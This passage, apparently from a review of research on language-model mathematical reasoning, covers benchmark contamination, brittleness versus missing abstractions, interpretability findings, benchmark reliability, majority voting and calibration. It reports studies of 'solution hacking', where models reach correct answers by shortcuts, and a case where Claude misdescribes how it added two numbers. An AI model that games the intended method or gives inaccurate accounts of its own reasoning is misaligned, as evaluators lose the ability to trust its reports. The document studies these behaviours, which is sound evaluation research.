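If the new problems are merely harder, the tested model and the comparison model should lose similar amounts of accuracy. The comparison works badly when the models start from very different scores, because a model that solves few of the old problems can't lose much accuracy. GSM-Symbolic had no comparison model known to be free of contamination, which is one reason its small gaps remain ambiguous.

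Format can affect scores as much as contamination can. The chat template alone lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.6 points. Old and new problems therefore need to be tested with the same prompt, output limit and method of extracting answers. Repeated attempts and paired problems reduce the noise, but a set as small as one AIME paper still needs more problems.

Memorisation is the better explanation when the accuracy gap between original and altered problems is largest for problems the model is most likely to have seen. When MATH-Perturb split its results by the problems' origin, they suggested memorisation in Llama 3.1 8B but not in o1-mini. Wrong answers that repeat the original solution also suggest memorisation, as long as ordinary mistakes would seldom produce the same number. The best evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on accuracy, such as asking the model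 to complete a truncated problem.

Even clear evidence of contamination does not show that a model lacks the skill to solve the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given the full text, and 53.6% when given only 60% of it. Suppose that it had memorised only the problems it answered from partial text, and that it also solved all of these from the full text. It would then have solved another 18.6% of the benchmark without recall, which is 40% of the problems it had not memorised. Those problems may be harder than the rest, since easy problems probably appear on more web pages, and the model could perhaps have solved many of the memorised ones without recall. Its accuracy on new problems as difficult as MATH-500 overall could therefore be well above 40%.

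## How can brittleness be told apart from a missing abstraction?

A brittle model has a working method but fails to use it for some ways of describing a problem, so it should recover when someone restates the problem or asks again. A model that lacks the abstraction fails however the problem is described, once the problem is outside the range of its training cases. Changing a failed problem one feature at a time often shows which diagnosis fits, but some results are ambiguous because a hint may either remind a model of a method or teach it one. The clearest cases of missing abstraction come from small models with known training data. Larger models seem to use methods that are general in some respects and narrow in others.

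### What each diagnosis predicts

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines two quantities that help make these predictions precise. Let x be a prompt and t any change that preserves its logic, such as a new set of names. The first, ε, is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the model's output distributions for x and t(x). The second, δ, concerns a rule that leads from x to a conclusion y. The model follows the rule to within δ if it gives y with probability at least 1 − δ.

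A brittle model gives inconsistent answers across descriptions of the same problem (large ε), but its error (δ) is small under at least one of them. A model that lacks the abstraction has a large δ under every description of cases beyond its training range. Its ε may still be small, because a model that answers 7 to every version of a question is perfectly consistent. Stable answers are therefore evidence of a general rule only if they are also correct.

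Højer's definitions apply to the next token, but two chains of thought can differ in almost every word and reach the same answer, so in practice testers have to compare final answers. A model can also have both faults, if it is brittle within its training range and has no rule for problems outside it.

### A diagnostic sequence for one failed problem

Suppose a model is asked how many patterns can be made by threading five beads on a string with a marked end, choosing from three crimson, two amber and two teal beads. This is the earlier word-counting problem in another setting, so the answer is 130. The model answers 210, the number of ways to arrange all seven beads. The table shows six changes a tester could make and what each result would suggest.

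| Step | Change | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Ask the same question 20 times | It has a method but uses it unreliably | The error is systematic |
| Rename | Make the beads red, blue and green | It is brittle to names | The names are not the cause |
| Restate | Ask about words made from letters | It is brittle to the setting | It may lack the method |
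| Supply the rule | Explain how to list the mixes of colours and count the orderings of each | It lacked the method or did not recall it | It misreads the question or cannot carry out the method |
| Supply a calculator | Let it hand over single calculations | Its arithmetic was at fault | The fault lies elsewhere |
| Enlarge | Use nine beads from five, four and four | Its method extends to this size | Errors accumulate or the method stops |

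One success after a change in wording is weak evidence that the change helped if the model also sometimes succeeds on the original. If the model fails all 20 attempts at the original, its success rate there is below about 14%, with 95% confidence, so 12 successes in 20 after the change would be a real difference. Repeated attempts are informative only if the temperature is above zero.

The restated problem needs new quantities, because the model may have memorised the standard version. Counting the four-letter words that can be made from two m's, two o's and two p's also involves six mixes, and the answer is 54. The tester should then try the same quantities with beads. If the model solves the letter version and fails the bead version with both sets of quantities, brittleness is the natural diagnosis. Malek and colleagues used a similar control when they moved their trivialised puzzles to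 new settings.

A model with a missing abstraction instead solves small cases in any setting, whether the problem uses beads, letters or something else, and fails in all of them above a certain size. Accumulated slips should lower accuracy more gradually, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 89% on the five-letter problem to 74% on the nine-letter one. A model that gets about 89% with five beads but never succeeds with nine probably has a method that stops working somewhere in between.

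The result is hardest to interpret when the model succeeds after the tester supplies the rule, because the model may have learned the rule in training and failed to recall it, or it may have learned it from the prompt. A weaker hint can help tell these cases apart. For example, the tester can remind the model that two beads stay in the box, which corrects the misreading behind the answer 210 without explaining how to count. If that hint is enough, the model already had a counting method.

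The choice of tool matters too. A calculator only does the arithmetic, but a model that can run code can list all 3⁵ = 243 colour patterns and discard those that use too many beads of one colour. It would then get the right answer without the counting rule, though it would have to understand the question to write the program.

The interpretation of even a clean result depends on how broadly the tester defines the abstraction. A model that can count words of any length but never arrangements of beads is brittle if the rule is "count the orderings of each mix", but it lacks the abstraction if the rule is "recognise any arrangement of repeated objects". A diagnosis should therefore name the rule that the model has or lacks.

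### Models with known training data

Zhao and colleagues knew exactly where the training range of their letter-string models ended. The models got every step and the answer right for all test strings that used pairs of operations from training, but for only 0.01% of those that combined the same operations in a new pair.

In one experiment, the training data contained three of the four possible pairs of instructions and left out two shifts in a row. When tested on the missing pair, the models carried out the first shift correctly every time, turning APPLE into PPLEA, for example, but almost never produced the right final string, PLEAP. In training, a first shift had always come before a move of 13 places along the alphabet. The rule "after a shift, move the letters along the alphabet" therefore fitted the examples as well as the intended rule, "follow the second instruction".

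Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on every string of three or five letters. The three-letter failures are more informative because a shorter string offers fewer chances for a slip, so accumulated errors cannot explain them, as they might on longer problems. In one test the model dropped a letter, which kept its answer at the familiar length. But the training data had given no sign that length could vary. When the researchers packed training texts together, which exposed the model to a range of lengths, it did better on new ones.

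In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that the task is only computation, because the model follows a fixed procedure and never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Reasoning models constantly do both, often after writing a word such as "wait".

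In the current version of the study, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They found the same pattern in models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters, and they also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the letter tasks. On new pairs of known operations, Llama 3 8B succeeded 8.5% of the time and Qwen3-14B succeeded 0.01% of the time. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both models failed every one-step problem.

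The results from these larger models still don't show what pretrained models can do in general. The prompts named the operations with arbitrary markers, and the models answered at random before fine-tuning, so they could learn what the markers meant only from the narrow fine-tuning set. Qwen3-14B may well be able to shift letters twice when asked in plain English. Restating the task that way would show whether the model lacked the rule or had tied it to a pattern of markers. Goedecke's point about choosing between approaches also still applies, because the larger models did the same fixed task.

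Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether models could learn to use zero as a number without seeing it used that way in their arithmetic training. They trained models on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10. They then tested the models on sums that contained zero or had zero as the answer, such as 2 + 6 + 0 and 3 − 3. None of the models learned to solve these, whether they had 800,000 parameters or 124 million, and first training them on ordinary English text did not help.

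Adding 64 examples of zero to the training set was enough for the model with language pretraining to solve over 60% of the test sums, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. The pretraining cut the number of examples needed by about 48% (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%), even though Zeng and colleagues had removed digits and mathematical symbols from the English text. They suggest that language gives a model concepts, perhaps including "nothing", that it can later connect to a new symbol.

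The failure without examples is partly due to missing information. A person who had seen 0 only at the end of 10 would also have to guess what 2 + 6 + 0 means. The sum 3 − 3 is a fairer test, because the model could in principle work out that the answer lies between 1 and −1. The main accuracy figures combine the two types of sum.

A control experiment shows that models can sometimes handle a new symbol. When Zeng and colleagues left out each of the other digits in turn, the models did best on those in the middle of the range and worst on zero and nine, or zero and seven in base eight. The held-out middle digits had more neighbours with similar internal representations, so the models may have been interpolating between known digits. A general rule for addition would work equally well for every digit the model had identified.

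Two open models with about 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, did no better on zero. The researchers gave them new symbols for all the digits, so they could not use what they already knew about 0. All the models had to answer without a chain of thought. The results are therefore good evidence that a network can fit its training sums without learning the general rule, but weak evidence about a large reasoning model that can work through an unfamiliar case.

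### Evidence from inside models

Looking at a network's internal computation can reveal whether it uses a general method. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the best-understood example, a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those, then learned to solve the rest.

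The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding two angles, and a full turn returns to the start, just as 113 counts as 0. This method works for every pair, including pairs absent from training, so the network has the abstraction. But the task has only 113 numbers, so we can't infer from this result how a network would handle numbers larger than any in training.

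*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B and similar models, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text, rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, for example that the result lies in a certain range or that a number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the probability of answers that fit its pattern, and together they usually make the right answer the most probable.

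Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar combination in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The paths combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Part of the last-digit path was also active in other kinds of text where the model needed the same sum, so that part was not tied to one wording.

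A model that adds by combining a last-digit path with an estimate of the sum's size is neither simply brittle nor simply missing an abstraction. The last-digit path is a real abstraction because it works for any numbers ending in 6 and 9, but the size estimate may be reliable only for numbers of familiar length. Such a model could get every two-digit sum right and still have no procedure that extends to 20 digits.

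Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, looked for larger patterns in eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model solved 3,800 problems from five collections. They then ran every solution through the model again, measured how strongly each part of the network responded, and grouped solutions with similar measurements.

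The groups rarely matched mathematical topics. In competition problems, a single topic dominated only one of 86 groups. Two language models judged that in about 80% of all groups, the most typical solutions shared a specific approach, such as checking a finite list of cases. For random selections of solutions, the figure was 6% or 11%, depending on the judge. When the researchers grouped the same solutions by wording instead, most groups matched topics.

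Goudarzi and colleagues tested the link more directly by asking the models for different approaches to the same problem. At least two of the solutions fell into different groups for 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. By contrast, paraphrases stayed in the original group 70% to 84% of the time in seven of the eight models.

These two rates are not directly comparable, because a problem with several prompts has several chances to produce a change. For the smallest Qwen model, paraphrases stayed in their group 72% of the time. If a problem had three approach prompts that behaved like independent paraphrases, all three would stay 0.72³ = 37% of the time. About 60% of such problems would count as changed, close to the 64% the study reports for this model. The result for Ministral-8B is much stronger, since 94% of problems changed and the same calculation gives about 45%.

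In *ConceptARC at Scale*, a similar analysis of visual puzzles, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found that models' internal representations group by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules differ. They take this as evidence of stable abstractions for those operations. Both studies suggest that models reuse methods across problems, which fits brittleness better than pure memorisation. But a reusable method can still work on only a narrow range of problems, and a group of similar solutions doesn't show where that range ends.

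### What an intervention can prove

An internal pattern may accompany a calculation without contributing to it. For example, part of the network might become active whenever a sum ends in 5, while the model gets its answer from somewhere else. To test whether the model uses that part, researchers change it during the calculation and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If the model does use it, replacing the signal for "ends in 5" with the signal for "ends in 8" should change the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 98.

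Two studies of arithmetic intervened on parts of the network itself. Nanda and colleagues removed the few frequencies that seemed to carry the modular addition, and performance collapsed, while removing the others did no harm. Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons linked to particular heuristics, and the model mainly got worse at the sums those heuristics should help with. Goudarzi and colleagues changed only the prompt, which changes the solution text and everything the network does with it, so their experiment can't identify which parts of the network carry out an approach.

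A successful intervention shows that the model depends on a component for the problems tested, but not that the component works on larger numbers or that the model has no other route to the answer. If an intervention has no effect, the component may still matter, because another part of the network may take over its role. Influence functions estimate which training documents mattered, but they don't identify which computation the model runs.

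The most useful diagnostic experiment would start with a component that the model needs on problems it solves. If that component is inactive when the model fails the bead problem, and activating it produces the right answer, the model had the method but didn't use it. If the component is active but still gives wrong results for every large instance, the method has a limited range.

### Right answers from invalid methods

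A right answer can hide a missing abstraction, though diagnosis usually starts with a wrong one. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues trained models to move letters along the alphabet and then shift their positions, and tested them on the same operations in the opposite order. The models got every intermediate step wrong but still reached the right final answer every time, because the order of these operations does not affect the result. When the researchers replaced one operation with another for which order matters, accuracy fell to zero.

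Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define "solution hacking" as reaching a correct answer by guessing, searching or a similar shortcut instead of the step the problem was meant to test. An automatic detector flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of the much older GPT-4.1's. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

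People can disagree about whether a shortcut is invalid. In one flagged solution, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the intended number theory. Yet a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is correct. The solution is therefore sound, although it gives little evidence of the intended skill.

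The detector's error rates also make the exact percentages uncertain. Compared with expert labels, it missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but with those error rates the detector underestimates the share of hacked solutions only if the true share is above about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses. The false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the detector flagged almost nothing, but the reported hacking rate for strong models on hard problems could be too high or too low.

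Forbidding shortcuts is more informative, because it shows whether a model has another method available. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest prompt lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. If the models had known valid methods and merely preferred shortcuts, this share should have risen. It did rise on easier competition problems, from 51.9% to 56.2%, under a prompt that required proof that no other answer was possible. Allowing models to decline complicates the result, since some gave up on problems they could have solved properly.

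### Rules that fit the examples

Puzzles that ask for an explicit rule make the method easier to check. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC contains 480 simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25% in early tests, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

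In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three newer models for both the finished grid and the rule. They presented each puzzle as a picture or as a grid of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. The table shows the percentage of grids the models got right on the first attempt at medium reasoning effort.

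| Solver | Number grids | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – |

With number grids, o3 did slightly better than people, but the models' rules were often not the intended ones. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for all the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude chose the second smallest of the least common numbers and happened to be right.

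With pictures, by contrast, a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea, although the grids were nearly always wrong. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for example. Scores therefore understate the models' ability to abstract from pictures and overstate it for number grids. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, so the rules are reasonable evidence of what the models did.

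More test grids per puzzle would also expose an accidental rule. Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model overall, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids for less than 24% of the puzzles. If a model solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none of them, these two percentages would be equal. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result is between these extremes, so models have probably learned some rules well and apply others unreliably or only approximately. Distinguishing unreliable from approximate rules requires examining the models' incorrect answers.

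### Does a large set of heuristics amount to an abstraction?

A table with 10,000 entries can store the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The schoolbook method needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Both give the same answers for numbers up to 99, but only the schoolbook method also works for three-digit numbers. Within the table's range, defining an abstraction by what a system can do doesn't distinguish the two, while defining it by how the system works does.

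The philosopher Ned Block argued for the second view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any conversational test within that length, but Block held that it would have no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

Even the "bag of heuristics" combines simple patterns to answer sums that need not have appeared in training, so language models are not tables of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The chain of thought would then help the model find a suitable answer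 without recording how it did so. In support, Kambhampati's group found that training on incorrect or irrelevant chains of thought did not lower a model's accuracy on a formal reasoning task.

This evidence is more about what the written steps mean than about how the model computes the answer. A model can describe carrying the 1 while adding by another valid method. Kambhampati's hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified which new problems a learned algorithm should solve but approximate retrieval should fail on.

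Højer makes a more general argument against calling the process reasoning. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token based on a limited stretch of text, so mathematically it is a Markov process, whose next state depends only on its current one. Its training rewards likely text and does not enforce logic, so any consistency reflects regularities in the data and is not guaranteed. But a correct calculator program with limited memory is also a Markov process, and it applies the rules of arithmetic without error. Being a Markov process therefore doesn't determine whether a particular model has learned a general rule.

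### Do human errors weaken the contrast?

People also make mistakes when only the description of a problem changes. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued that such changes shouldn't affect a rational decision-maker and showed that they often do affect real people. Goedecke argues more generally that people reason from templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and do badly outside their own field, so these faults can't prove that a model's reasoning is fake.

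A single failure under rewording does not prove that a model cannot reason. Brittleness and a missing abstraction are still different problems, in people as well as in models. A student who knows how to add may slip on a six-digit sum and correct it on a second attempt, while a student who has only memorised a table of two-digit sums will fail however often the teacher asks.

Experiments that give people and models the same problems can test whether both fail in the same way. Beger and colleagues found that people's rules captured the intended idea considerably more often than the best models' rules did. The comparison isn't quite even, because people saw pictures and the models did best on number grids. For example, Gemini could sort objects by colour number only because its version of the puzzle contained numbers. The human data also included rules only for puzzles that people had solved.

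Researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters once an answer can be checked. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Bubeck also attributed the collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but gave no new results on the same puzzles. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, one of Beger's co-authors, wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason so that people can trust them where checking is hard. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, proposes that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

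## How far does a benchmark score predict reliability in use?

A benchmark score predicts accuracy in use well only if users' questions are of the same kinds as the benchmark's, in about the same proportions. Even a correct estimate of accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes every time, or whether it states lower confidence when it is wrong. In recent tests, models' confidence fell on harder problems, but by less than their accuracy did. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) have also improved more in accuracy than in consistency.

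### Accuracy depends on the mix of problems

Suppose each request belongs to one of n kinds. Kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the traffic, and the model solves a share aᵢ of it. The shares add up to 1, so accuracy in use is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

If a model solves 95% of familiar problems and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of the problems it receives in use are unfamiliar, its accuracy in use is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. The model would score 95% on a test of only familiar problems, so its error rate in use, 10%, is twice its error rate on the test. The unfamiliar problems produce 60% of the errors in use.

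Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, tested models on 65 problems from MATH and 65 from a competition website. Claude Opus solved 93.9% of the MATH problems and 56.9% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 75% on this even mix, but would be 86% if four fifths of the problems resembled MATH and 64% if only one fifth did. The difference between the sets may not be due to familiarity, because they also differ in topic and probably in difficulty. Over half of the website problems concern counting and probability, compared with 9% of the MATH problems. However, the same calculation applies to any way of dividing problems into kinds.

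The mix of tasks can also determine which model performs better. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding an order, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the company's records ended up exactly as they should. Overall, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 65.4%. Opus led 80.7% to 76.3% on retail tasks, but GPT-5.4 led 68.1% to 50.0% on travel bookings. For a company that handles only these two kinds of task, Opus would succeed more often only if more than about 80% of requests were retail.

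The proportions of familiar and unfamiliar requests are rarely known. Companies seldom publish their users' requests, and benchmark designers choose problems they can mark, whether or not those problems are typical. Sorting requests into the two groups also requires knowing what is in the training data. Without the proportions, we can conclude only that accuracy in use lies between 70% and 95%.

The share of each type of problem also changes over time. A tutoring service may get more exam questions in spring, and users may give a model harder problems once it handles the easy ones. A model's accuracy on each type can change too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that companies move databases, change data formats and update tools after an agent has passed its tests, and they recommend repeating the tests over time.

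An operator can avoid estimating the weights by grading the model's answers to a random sample of real requests. With 400 requests and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. But someone has to know the right answers, and the result only measures accuracy on past requests.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Two models that are both right 90% of the time can differ greatly in use. Suppose one fails at random in 10% of its attempts at any problem, while the other always fails on a fixed 10% of problems and always solves the rest. Each model makes five attempts, and the user takes the majority answer. With random errors, at least three of the five attempts are right with probability

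0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

With fixed errors, all five attempts give the same result, so voting leaves accuracy at 90%. The table gives percentages for these two cases and for a mixed one, where the model always fails on 5% of problems and its other errors are random.

| Errors | One attempt | Majority of five | pass@5 | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 90 | 99.1 | 99.999 | 59.0 |
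| Half random, half fixed | 90 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| All fixed | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Pass@k matters to a user who can try several times and recognise a right answer, while the all-k-correct rate (often written pass^k) matters to one who needs the same task done properly every time. The two are equal when the model fails the same problems on every attempt, and the gap between them grows with the share of errors that vary between attempts.

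Researchers can estimate pass@k and the all-k-correct rate from N attempts at a task, c of them successful, by considering every possible selection of k attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share of selections with at least one success, 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimate of the all-k-correct rate is the share with only successes, C(c, k)/C(N, k). For 12 successes in 20 attempts, the estimates are 99.6% for pass@5 and 5.1% for the all-five-correct rate.

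Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the business tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, that figure would be about 0.03%, so the model must complete many tasks almost every time and fail on others most of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, was much less predictable. It succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, but it managed all 20 on only 10.9% of tasks and at least one on 89.4%. On 78% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Retrying would help such a model if the operator could detect failures and undo their effects, since a second attempt at a refund may otherwise pay the customer twice.

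The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) tests models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Claude Opus on 17, but Opus succeeded in all eight attempts on six tasks, while Gemini did so on none.

Stronger models may have a larger share of errors that recur on every run. *CausalDS* (2026) ran three models ten times on 45 data-science tasks. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k (at least one of k runs correct) stayed close to its all-k-correct rate, so repeating a task hardly changed the result. The two rates moved far apart for GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, whose pass@5 came close to Astra's.

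### How much does voting help in practice?

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested four open-weight reasoning models and four others, with eight attempts per problem. On MATH-500, majority voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other test sets, it removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. In the example with purely random errors, a vote of five removes 91%. Most errors in these tests must therefore have come from problems that the models usually got wrong.

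Althoubi compared each Qwen3 model with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over two model sizes and five test sets. But the remaining wrong answers matched each other more often. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B to the same problem matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Disagreement between attempts therefore exposes a smaller share of a reasoning model's errors.

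Voting, or taking the most common answer from several attempts, can lower accuracy. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and its wrong attempts all give the same answer, the majority answer from five attempts is right 16% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. Because attempts can agree on a wrong answer, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on medical records, separates unanimous answers that are right from those that are wrong.

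Asking several models the same question is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

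*Odds Law* (2026) shows that extra votes help less when voters' errors are correlated. If the errors of n voters have correlation γ, their vote share varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If most voters are wrong on a problem, adding more of them cannot correct the answer.

### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar problems?

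A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

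Overall calibration can hide overconfidence on unfamiliar problems. Suppose the model in the first example states 95% confidence on familiar problems and 90% on unfamiliar ones. Its average confidence is 94% and its accuracy is 90%, a gap of four points. On the unfamiliar problems alone, the gap is 20 points.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one task, a model received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and estimated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the actual age. When the margin narrowed from 20 years to one, the true probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%, but stated confidence fell only from 80.5% to 34.2%. The models were therefore underconfident at the 20-year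 margin and overconfident at the one-year margin.

The five reasoning models adjusted much better. Their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. But the prompt stated the margin, so the models could see what made the question hard, which may not be possible with an unfamiliar problem.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence on unsolved problems. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of curved spaces using differential equations) that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and settled nine of them, or 10.3%. Stating 50% for every conjecture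 would have been more accurate by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

Some of this overconfidence comes from how the conjectures were selected. If the model's estimates contain random errors, the conjectures it picks because it rated them highly will tend to be ones it overrated. Asking for exactly 100 conjectures may also have pushed some estimates up to the 50% threshold. Still, these effects are unlikely to explain the whole 51-point gap.

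The ranking was more useful than the percentages. A randomly chosen settled conjecture had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsettled one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the standard error is about 10 points with only nine successes, and several of the conjectures had closely related proofs.

Calibration also varies between recent models on questions with known answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that look up information. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

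Training can improve calibration, but the gains may not carry over fully to new kinds of question. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on science and trivia questions. The training also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on those questions, but did not close it. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate programs trained to predict a model's errors often lost their advantage on questions about code or general facts.

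Confidence, then, usually falls as problems get harder, but not enough. None of these experiments varied familiarity while keeping difficulty the same, so they do not show how much of the overconfidence comes from unfamiliarity itself.

### Rephrased problems for tutoring

Teachers often reword a problem so that students cannot copy answers. Kirtane and colleagues did the same to test language models. They wrote four new versions of each of their 130 problems, changing the story and the variable names but keeping the numbers and the answer. Of 34 models, 28 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9% and both Claude models lost 3.3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. The largest loss was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

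The small losses mean little, since GPT-5's loss equals one problem out of 130. The type of rewrite also came from a pilot test on one problem, where it gave the best models the most trouble.

At least one rewrite changes the mathematics. In the original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali got 4x additional dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x = 5. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give Alice y signed copies. Alice would still have 16 first editions, so the equation becomes (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), which gives y = 8. The answer key still has 5, so a correct answer would be marked wrong. For a tutoring service, the 37-point gap between problem sets for Claude Opus is probably the more important result, because rewording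 alone lowered its score much less.

### Errors passed between stages

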